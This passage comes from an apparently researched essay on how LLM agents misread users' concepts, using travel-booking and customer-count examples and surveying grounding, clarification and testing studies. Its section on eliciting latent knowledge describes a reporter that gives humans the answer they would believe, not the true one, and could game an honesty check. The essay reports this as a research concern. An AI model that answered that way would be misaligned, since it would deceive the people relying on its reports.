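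Sometimes one side lacks a category that the other uses. The traveller distinguishes bookings for herself from bookings she made for someone else, but the database only records who paid. The traveller can also be the one who lacks the category. She may plan to skip her outbound flight and use only the return, without knowing that many airlines treat the two flights as one contract and cancel the return if a passenger misses the first.

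Finally, the person and the agent may disagree about when a task is done. The agent may count a refund as complete when the tool returns "accepted", while the traveller is still waiting for the money to reach her card. A coding agent may treat a bug as fixed once the tests pass, but the person who reported it wants customers to be able to log in again.

### Counting active customers

Suppose a manager at the travel company asks an agent, "How many active customers do we have?" She means customers who paid for a trip in the past 12 months. The agent counts the accounts marked "active" in the database's "status" column, but the engineers use "active" for any account that nobody has closed.

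| | Status "active" | Status "closed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in the past 12 months | 5,600 | 400 | 6,000 |
| Did not pay | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The agent answers 8,000, but by the manager's definition the answer is 6,000. If she counts people rather than accounts, and 600 of those 6,000 are second accounts belonging to people already on the list, the answer is 5,400.

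The error can also reverse a trend. If the company had 7,500 open accounts and 6,500 paying ones a year earlier, the agent would report growth of 6.7%, even though the number of paying accounts, which the manager cares about, had fallen by 7.7%.

Nothing in the exchange reveals the difference. The manager's word matches the value in the database, the query runs, and 8,000 is a believable number. The two definitions agree on 7,200 of the 10,000 accounts. If she checked ten accounts at random, she would have a 96% chance of finding at least one disagreement (1 − 0.72¹⁰). But she is more likely to check customers she remembers, and the two definitions always agree on those because they have travelled recently and still have open accounts.

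Matching totals wouldn't prove that the definitions match either. If only 400 open accounts had not paid, instead of 2,400, both counts would come to 6,000, but the two definitions would still classify 800 accounts differently. With the numbers in the table, an agent asked to send a discount to inactive customers would send it to 400 people who had recently bought a trip and miss 2,400 who had not.

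### How people establish that they mean the same thing

People risk the same misunderstandings with one another, and Clark and Brennan (1991) explain in *Grounding in Communication* how people usually avoid them. Conversation depends on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and believe they share. People add to it through a process called grounding. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The goal is for both to believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes".

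Clark and Brennan analyse a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Her first reply shows that she heard the end of his question but wasn't sure she had understood it. In Clark and Brennan's account, a listener may fail to notice an utterance, notice it without hearing it properly, hear it without understanding it, or understand what the speaker meant.

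People look for positive evidence that they have been understood as well as for signs of misunderstanding. A listener can provide this evidence by paying attention, acknowledging what the speaker said, or continuing in a way that fits. An unsuitable reply exposes a misunderstanding, as when Groucho Marx says, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico asks where to meet him.

An ontology mismatch can pass all of these checks. "I've cancelled your trip" is a suitable reply to "Cancel my trip" whichever meaning of "trip" the agent used. According to Clark and Brennan, people also try to keep their joint effort low. The traveller therefore has little reason to question a reply that fits.

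Two parties can also have the same information without it being common knowledge between them. The manager may know what the status column records, but that doesn't help her interpret the agent's answer if she doesn't know the agent relied on that column. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that an experiment on common ground must therefore keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common knowledge among the participants.

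### Grounding in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared real conversations with LLM assistants, from WildChat and Bing Chat, with conversations from the MultiWOZ collection, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, for example as a clarification, an acknowledgement or a correction.

They report that LLMs were a third as likely as humans to start a clarification. The humans in that comparison were the LLMs' own users, who clarified in 6% of turns, while the LLMs did so in 2%. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of turns, so the LLMs' rate was not unusual for assistants.

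Other differences are more convincing. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as LLM assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Restatements and corrections together made up 23% of users' turns with LLMs and 7% with human assistants. LLMs also overused acknowledgements, which Shaikh and colleagues say gives a false sense of understanding. But the tasks differ across the three collections, so some of these gaps may come from what people asked for.

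Misunderstandings tended to continue once they had started. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns were attempts to deal with a misunderstanding. After one such turn, the next was another 30% of the time. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. The first misunderstanding may have caused the next, but some requests may also have been difficult from the start.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 WildChat requests. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a question only about 2% of the time when the test called for one. The program that selected the requests was only modestly better than chance at predicting how users would respond (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Many of the questions the test called for may therefore have been unnecessary, but the result is still good evidence that these models rarely asked anything.

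These logs can't show how common ontology mismatch is, because users correct a misunderstanding only if they notice it. The manager who accepts the figure of 8,000 would look like a satisfied user in the data.

### Translating a goal into another picture of the world

Before LLM agents existed, de Blanc (2011) studied a related problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's goal may refer to things in its own model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, a problem he calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, it needs a way to translate the goal.

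De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one. If U₀ is how much the agent values each old state, then the value of a new state is

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · U₀(old state), summed over all old states.

He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. The agent should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same answer as it would by using its own model.

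In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best map his program found looks like this:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
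| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal translates well. New place 5 gets a value of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent should still go to the right end. But if its goal had been to stand in old place 2, new place 2 would get a value of 1 and new place 3 a value of 0.503. The map doesn't determine whether new place 3, the middle one, counts as old place 2.

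De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also uses only the structure of the two models, so it ignores why anyone wanted the goal. The traveller's understanding and the database could match on every booking and every likely result of a cancellation, and still differ on whether her brother's room belongs to her trip.

### Honest translation and plausible answers

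In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could train an AI system to translate what it knows into human terms. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI system predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The person uses simple categories for the diamond's location, such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead represent what is at each point in space. An honest reporter, which they call a direct translator, would find the point where the diamond is and choose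 the matching category.

Training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. In cases where people can tell what happened, the two reporters give the same answers, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

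The same difference could change the answer when the traveller asks whether she has her money back. Suppose the database shows a credit of 640. A direct translator would answer no, because a credit is not what she means by money. A human simulator would answer yes if the confirmation email would lead her to believe she had her money back.

Christiano and colleagues consider ways to favour the direct translator and find that each could fail. One is to penalise complicated reporters during training, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But as the predictor becomes more detailed, the translation may get more complicated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could satisfy this by using that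 state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to describe, from those that fit the video.

These arguments concern what could go wrong in the worst case and don't show that current agents contain human simulators. According to the paper that presents them, this translation problem might be anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty. The paper expresses doubt that people and AI systems would differ as neatly as classical and quantum physics do, and more concern about models with messy internal categories that have no short description. The travel agent is an easier case, because a person can open the database and see what TR-208 contains.

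Different concepts can also lead an agent to misjudge what someone values. Suppose a traveller always pays more to avoid flights that land after ten at night, because she would miss the last train home. An agent with no concept of the last train home may conclude that she dislikes late flights, and then reject a cheap one to a city where she can walk to her hotel. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of error mathematically for systems that infer values from behaviour. It proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together, and reports an experiment in which human participants seemed to do this when interpreting someone else's actions. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can try to align their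 values.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

One might check an agent's concept of a word by asking for a definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this check works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition as well as wrong examples.

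They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and the correct interpretation as f*. A keystone is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if f = f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its f differs from f* elsewhere. An exam made of keystones is valid for people, but it may not be valid for a model that misunderstands concepts in ways people don't.

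To test this, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. In a separate test, they asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a new query whether the result was an example of that concept.

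The paper doubles the error rates for yes-or-no questions, so that 1 means chance performance. The table converts those rates back into ordinary percentages.

| Model | Wrong classifications | Failed to produce | Failed to edit | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
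| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

All four models misclassified about a quarter of the examples, but probably for different reasons. GPT-4o and Claude often rejected their own classifications, so they seem to have applied the concept inconsistently. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were self-consistent, but their classifications still differed from the experts', which looks more like a stable concept with a different boundary. However, a model may mostly produce typical examples, and consistency on those wouldn't show that it treats unusual ones consistently.

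In an automated version, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, then graded the answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not agree with its own answer. The reported rate of 0.62 means the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, because a model may also accept its own wrong answers.

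The study is strong evidence that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, but weaker evidence that these failures are unlike human ones, because the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but many students can recite a definition they can't apply. Some failures may also reflect a lack of skill, since a poet can know what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still write a bad one.

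### Robins, penguins and birds

Another way to compare concepts is to look at how models represent words internally. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used data from three psychology studies of the 1970s in which people rated how well items fitted categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

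The researchers tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and grouped the items by the distance between them. The models' groups scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groups. BERT-large scored 0.60 with only 340 million parameters, so size was not the most important factor.

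They then compared each item's closeness to its category's name with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.15 for most models of the kind that chatbots use, and 0.38 for BERT. In these embeddings, the categories roughly matched people's, but the order from typical to unusual members was mostly missing.

This fits the pattern in which two parties agree on a category in general and differ on unusual members, but the evidence is indirect. These correlations come from the input layer, before the model has processed a word in context. Correlations were generally even weaker in the later layers whose groups best matched the human categories. But a model whose embeddings match people's ratings poorly might still answer correctly that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers also needed access to the embeddings, so they could not test closed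 models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Shani and colleagues conclude that LLMs compress information more efficiently than people do, but lose nuance in doing so. In their scoring, groups do better when their members lie close together in embedding space. The program that formed the models' groups searches for such groups, while the people who rated furniture and birds in the 1970s had no such aim. The models' better scores therefore come partly from how the groups were formed and scored.

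### Little evidence from agents in use

None of these studies measures how often an agent acts on a different concept from its user's. Mancoridis and colleagues tested questions and short exercises, Shani and colleagues tested embeddings, and the chat logs contain only the misunderstandings that users noticed. Studies of failed agent runs can't easily measure this either, because the recordings include what the user wrote but seldom what she meant by it.

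*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to agents' everyday use of words by comparing posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with posts from Reddit. It covers five pairs of communities on matching topics, with 15 concepts in each pair, and measures the distance between the average contexts in which agents and people used each concept. Agents and people organised language differently even on the same topic. Agents reproduced human usage closely in discussions of the philosophy of mind, perhaps because their training data contains so much writing on the subject. A larger distance doesn't prove that a word means something different to agents, because contexts can also differ in style or subject. Similar contexts don't guarantee the same meaning either, since an agent may use "refund" in the same contexts as people do but still count travel credit as a refund.

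*Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) proposes that agents should negotiate meaning while they work, instead of relying on fixed schemas, and should act only once they agree well enough. The paper describes a protocol but leaves its evaluation to later work. The hardest problem may be knowing when the parties agree, because two agents could both accept "cancel the trip" and still mean different things by it.

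A direct study would have to record each user's definitions before the agent started and include cases where different definitions lead to different actions. In the active customers example, those cases would be the 2,400 open accounts that hadn't paid and the 400 closed accounts that had.

### Do capable models converge on the same concepts?

Some researchers expect models' concepts to become more alike as the models improve. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that as they improve, models converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if their designs and training data differ. This is plausible because text and images both come from the same world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree about what models converge towards.

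How similar two models appear depends on how researchers measure similarity. One method finds an item's nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both. If six of the ten nearest neighbours of "hotel" are the same in both models, the overlap is 60%. Other methods compare the pattern of similarities among all the items. Two models can both place "hostel" and "guesthouse" closest to "hotel", but at different distances from it.

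Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected such scores for the similarity that would arise by chance. Comparing many layers of large models can inflate the scores, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. After the correction, larger models still agreed more on which items were neighbours, but the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. This suggests that models converge on which items are alike, but not on how the whole set of items is arranged.

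*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes the second half of that conclusion. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, and the paper shows that correcting this maximum can itself remove the trend. It treats global convergence as an open question, which seems right while the result depends so heavily on the correction.

Similar representations also don't guarantee similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike in how they represented the input and diverged in the later steps that led to an answer. On one overall measure of similarity, where 1 means the same pattern, trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864. Untrained models have learned nothing, so a high score alone is poor evidence of shared concepts.

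Most of these comparisons are between models, but the traveller needs a model whose concepts match hers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the representation that models converge on, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cautions that a shared statistical model doesn't prove there is a single reality behind it. Models could also have similar representations because they learned from similar text.

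Convergence would probably help more with some concepts than with others. Robins differ from penguins whatever anyone calls them, so any good model of the world is likely to separate the two. An "active customer", however, is whatever a particular company or manager has decided to count. A more capable model might guess the manager's definition more often from her job and her earlier requests. But even a model that represented the company's accounts perfectly would contain both the group of 6,000 and the group of 8,000, and would still have to find out which she meant.

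## What asking, restating and checking recover

An agent that has found two possible meanings of "active customer" can ask the manager which one she wants. It can also say how it understands the request before it acts, or check the result afterwards. All three methods work only if they reveal the difference between what the agent understood and what the user meant.

### When a question is worth its cost

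Questions take up the user's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard rule from decision theory. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each possible intent θ, and let U(θ, a) be how well action a would serve a user with that intent. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

V(b) = max Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a), summed over all intents θ, with the maximum taken over actions a.

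An answer y would change the agent's probabilities to b_y. The value of a question is the improvement the agent can expect from hearing the answer:

value of question = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b), summed over all possible answers y.

The agent asks if this is greater than the cost of the question.

Suppose the traveller hasn't mentioned her brother, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants to keep the hotel. These are its possible losses, with invented amounts:

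| Action | She wants everything cancelled (90%) | She wants the hotel kept (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel everything | €0 | €300 to find another room | €30 |
| Cancel everything except the hotel | €20 for cancelling it later | €0 | €18 |
| Ask first | €2 of her time | €2 of her time | €2 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to leave the hotel alone for now, with an expected loss of €18. Asking costs €2 and avoids that loss. With these amounts, the agent should ask whenever the chance that she wants the hotel is between about 0.7% and 90%. An agent that asked only when it was less than 80% sure would cancel the room without asking.

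Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares asking with acting immediately.

### How often agents ask

Agents often fail to ask when they should. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave six models either full descriptions of software problems or vague summaries of them. The models could question a simulated user who had the full description. When told only that they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 81%.

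Prompting Sonnet 3.5 to check carefully for missing information cut its misses to 9%, but the model then also asked questions on 24% of the full descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on nearly every description under that prompt, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any under any prompt. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on gaps in the information they were given, which often become apparent only during the work. For example, an agent has to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but nothing defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps in database tasks and 35% in software tasks. GPT-5.4's questions covered 23% and 27%. Between 46% and 74% of these models' questions addressed none of the gaps.

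Other tests found similar problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one in which agents tended to invent missing tool arguments instead of asking for them, and another in which ten models asked too few questions, especially in longer conversations. Extra reasoning may not be enough to fix this. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), it improved the code that models wrote from complete requirements more than it improved their questions about incomplete ones.

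### What the answers recover

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent direct measurement. Its 100 tasks were built from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client before it started, but then had to finish the job alone. The table compares two models tested in *SWE-Clar* with two from HiL-Bench.

| Test and model | No questions | Questions allowed | All details given |
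|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| HiL-Bench databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| HiL-Bench databases, GPT-5.4 | Near 0% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
| HiL-Bench software, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| HiL-Bench software, GPT-5.4 | Near 0% | 1.3% | 67.3% |

In SWE-Clar, asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Agents probably did better there than in HiL-Bench partly because SWE-Clar's instructions told them to clarify important details, while HiL-Bench left them to decide when to ask. HiL-Bench also requires an agent to resolve every gap in a task. An agent that found each of four gaps 80% of the time, independently, would find all four only 41% of the time. However, HiL-Bench counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which makes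 success easier.

GPT-6 Astra had the best result of the nine models in SWE-Clar, but still failed 33 of the 100 jobs after asking questions. Models may do worse with real clients, because the simulated client answered from a complete list of requirements and a second model checked its replies.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to ask for information that affects the result and that a user is likely to have, such as an error message rather than the state of a program's cache manager, which few users could describe. With the trained model asking, a coding agent solved about as many problems as it did with GPT-5 asking, after an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

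### Questions nobody thinks to ask

The expected-value rule covers only the intents the agent considers. If the agent considers no meaning of "trip" except TR-208, it gives no probability to the traveller wanting to keep the hotel. It then calculates an expected loss of zero for cancelling everything, so a €2 question seems not worth asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a question has no positive information value if the answer cannot change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. The traveller won't raise the matter either, because she thinks her request was clear.

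Some questions are also useless because the user would give the same answer under either meaning. She would say yes to "Shall I cancel your trip?" whichever meaning the agent had in mind. Asking "Shall I cancel both flights, the transfer and the hotel?" would reveal the difference, even if the agent had never suspected one.

Sometimes the user doesn't have the answer. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The payment records show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but the agent could find it in the records.

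Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 tasks like this, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covers at most two of them, and the agent can discover the rest from files, records or experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.1% of the tasks when the instruction stated every requirement, but only 10.9% on the first attempt when it had to work some of them out. Scores for all eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. The researchers designed the tasks around missing requirements, so the drop doesn't show how often ordinary requests fail.

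They also examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of opening instructions omitted something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. Agents could therefore avoid many questions by checking the project first, though they would still need to ask about things only the user knows.

### Writing down more of the request

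Requirements can also go into the instructions from the start. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, then checked whether the models' answers met each one.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models were better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) than requirements that applied only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. The traveller's condition would probably be even harder to guess, because it concerns her own brother, whereas the researchers chose requirements that many developers might share.

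Compliance with unstated requirements is also less stable when the model changes. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of them, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim. A developer who hasn't written that requirement down might not think to test for it.

Stating every requirement also makes models less likely to follow each one. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 in the prompt the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-4o's successes were independent, it would meet all 19 in fewer than 5% of its answers (0.85¹⁹). Some requirements conflicted, but models also followed others less often without any obvious conflict.

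Yang and colleagues therefore had a program search for the best set of requirements to state. The search raised Llama's average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%, partly by dropping requirements the model already met without being told. For the travel agent, this suggests using the prompt to describe the hotel rather than to ask for a friendly tone. The models tested are old by late 2026, so newer ones may handle longer lists.

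Borderline examples can help when a written definition leaves the boundary of a concept unclear. The manager could tell the agent, "Count Ana, who closed her account after paying for a trip in May. Don't count Ben, whose account is open but who last paid three years ago." These two cases distinguish her definition from the database's, while an open account with a recent payment would fit both definitions. They don't settle whether one person with two accounts counts twice, because the manager didn't think to include such a case. There seems to be little direct evidence of how much such examples help agents.

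### Reading the plan back

Before acting, the agent can tell the user what it is about to do. Repeating the user's messages, as Laban and colleagues did in RECAP and SNOWBALL, gives the model the facts again but doesn't show the user how the model interpreted them.

A useful read-back lists the items the agent will change and those it will leave alone: "I will cancel both flights, the transfer and the hotel. Nothing on this trip will stay booked." The traveller can spot the mistake without knowing how the database defines a trip.

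Agents' plans may leave out what a reviewer most needs to see. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what coding agents worked out before editing against checked lists of points they should have covered. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make changes, but 41.6% of those about constraints and how to test the result. Codex covered 65.6% and 37.1%. An agent may respect a constraint without writing it down, but someone who reviews only the plan can't tell whether it will.

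Making a plan does not by itself fix a misreading. When Liu and colleagues had three models plan before acting in TiGanEval, none completed more tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at 3.1%, Kimi K3 fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. Those drops are only three tasks and two tasks, so they are weak evidence that planning hurts performance. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then carried out an incomplete plan. The experiment did not test what a user would have caught by reading the plans.

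SWE-Clar suggests that a read-back could give useful warning of requirements the software may miss. After the agent had questioned the client, one copy of it wrote the software while another, starting from the same conversation, answered questions about the requirements. Depending on the model, the software met 86.3% to 91.3% of the requirements that the second copy had explained correctly, but only 33.9% to 68.4% of those it had explained incorrectly.

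Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement missing from the original request, the agents explained it incorrectly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases. A read-back could catch those misunderstandings, but not the requirements that an agent explained correctly and then failed to implement, which made up 6.1% to 7.8% of the total. Li and colleagues kept the two copies separate, so they didn't measure how much correcting the explanations would have improved the software.

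### Checking calls and outcomes

A stricter tool schema can rule out some mistakes before the call runs. The travel company could replace cancel_booking with separate tools for cancelling one booking and cancelling a whole trip, so that a trip number could no longer pass as a booking number. It could also require the model to specify cash or credit for every refund. This would make the choice visible, but the model could still enter a valid value that the traveller didn't want.

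An outcome test, which checks the database after the run, would catch the lost hotel booking whether the mistake came from a rewording, a bad summary or the database's meaning of "trip". But the test has to be based on the traveller's request. If the agent writes it after deciding that everything in TR-208 should be removed, the test will pass when the hotel booking is gone.

A test can also be wrong, so Li and colleagues ran their tests on software they had deliberately made faulty and confirmed that the tests rejected it. The travel company could likewise check that its test rejects a run that cancels the hotel.

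*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how to automate tests of an agent's individual steps. Their software records each step of a run and compares it with what should have happened. It can also replace the model with scripted replies, which makes the test repeatable. A scripted request to cancel the hotel booking could show that the system blocks the request while a lock is in place, but it can't show how often a real model would make it.

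Someone or something also has to act on a failed check. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs in TiGanEval. In 21 of them, the agent ran a test that revealed the problem, but the agent didn't fix it in any of its four submissions. A harness that blocked delivery until the test passed would not depend on the agent to act on the failure.

The harness can require the user's confirmation before an irreversible step, since checking the outcome afterwards is too late if the agent has already given up the last room in town. The traveller would probably say yes to "Confirm cancellation of TR-208?", whereas a list that includes the hotel gives her a chance to object. Asking her to confirm every small step could teach her to click without reading, so it makes sense to save confirmations for steps she can't undo.

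A second model can review the work, but it may make the same mistake as the first. Suppose the agent misreads "trip" in 10% of requests. If a reviewer misreads it just as often but independently, both will misread 1% of requests. If the reviewer repeats the agent's misreading 80% of the time, that rises to 8%. The reviewer is more likely to repeat the misreading if it sees only the agent's brief, because the brief already contains the agent's reading.

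Reviewers probably do better with a specific question than with a general request to check the work. In Yang and colleagues' study, language models checked answers against one stated requirement at a time and agreed with people 95.6% of the time on average, though the researchers warn that such checkers can favour models from their own family. A specific question, such as "Is the hotel still booked?", also helps only if someone knows to ask it.

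### Which repair suits which failure

Direct measurements of how schemas, confirmation and second-model review affect agents are hard to find, so their entries are based on how the repairs work.

| Repair | Prompt sensitivity | Semantic drift | Ontology mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Limited, since the prompt can also change whether the agent asks | Restores a lost condition if the agent notices the gap | Works if the question names the affected items |
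| Written specification | Leaves less to the model's defaults | Works if it reaches every agent and summary intact | Covers only the terms someone thought to define |
| Borderline examples | Little effect | Little effect | Show where the user draws the boundary |
| Plan read back | Exposes a bad choice before the agent acts | Works if the user notices what is missing | Works if the plan lists items and not just "the trip" |
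| Stricter schema | Rejects invalid calls under any wording | Can't restore a lost condition | Separates meanings the designer knew about |
| Outcome test | Catches a bad result under any wording | Works if the test comes from the original request | Works if the test uses the user's definition |
| Confirmation | Gives the user a chance to stop a bad choice | Works if the user sees what will change | Works if it lists the affected items |
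| Second model | May catch a poor choice | Needs the original request | Weak if it shares the first model's reading |

### Formal shared ontologies

Most of these repairs deal with a difference in concepts one request at a time. A more ambitious proposal is to have every agent work from one formal description of what exists and what can happen. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, define such a world as

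W = (E, R, S, A, T, C),

where E is the set of entities, R the relations between them, S the possible states, A the permitted actions, T the rule for how actions change the state, and C the constraints.

For the travel company, the entities would include travellers and bookings, and one relation would record who will use each booking. A constraint could prevent an agent that cancels the payer's trip from also cancelling a room that someone else will use. Agents could change the shared state only through declared actions, so an orchestrator and its sub-agents could no longer each rely on their own version of what a trip contains.

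Mantsivoda and Gavrilina recommend this approach only for areas with stable concepts, explicit rules and a state that every agent can inspect, such as finance or business administration. They consider it a poor fit for robots in unfamiliar places, where a system has to work out what exists from what it perceives. Travel bookings fit the first description fairly well. But the traveller hasn't agreed to the company's ontology, so an agent would still have to translate her words into it. If the designers never thought to record who will use a room, every agent would lack that information.

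The proposal's benefits for LLM agents remain unproven. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina offer their own platform, Ontobox, as evidence that such a system can be built, but this doesn't show that its agents misread fewer requests. A fair test would compare agents with and without the shared ontology on the same requests.

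## Whether stronger models end these failures or only make them rarer

The travel company could also leave its agent as it is and wait for a better model. How much that would help depends on what has improved in the model and whether the agent had the information it needed.

### Size, training and reasoning

A stronger model may have more parameters, better training, or more time to reason before it answers. A new release often changes all three, so comparing it with an old one can't show which change helped.

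A few comparisons change only one factor, such as size, reasoning or training. Qwen3 comes in several sizes, and users can switch its reasoning on or off, so each can be tested separately. The two DeepSeek models in Roig's benchmark shared an architecture, so the later one's much higher score probably came from better training. Training can also matter more than size, which may be why the wording of the molecule questions affected Qwen2.5-72B more than the smaller but newer Qwen3 models.

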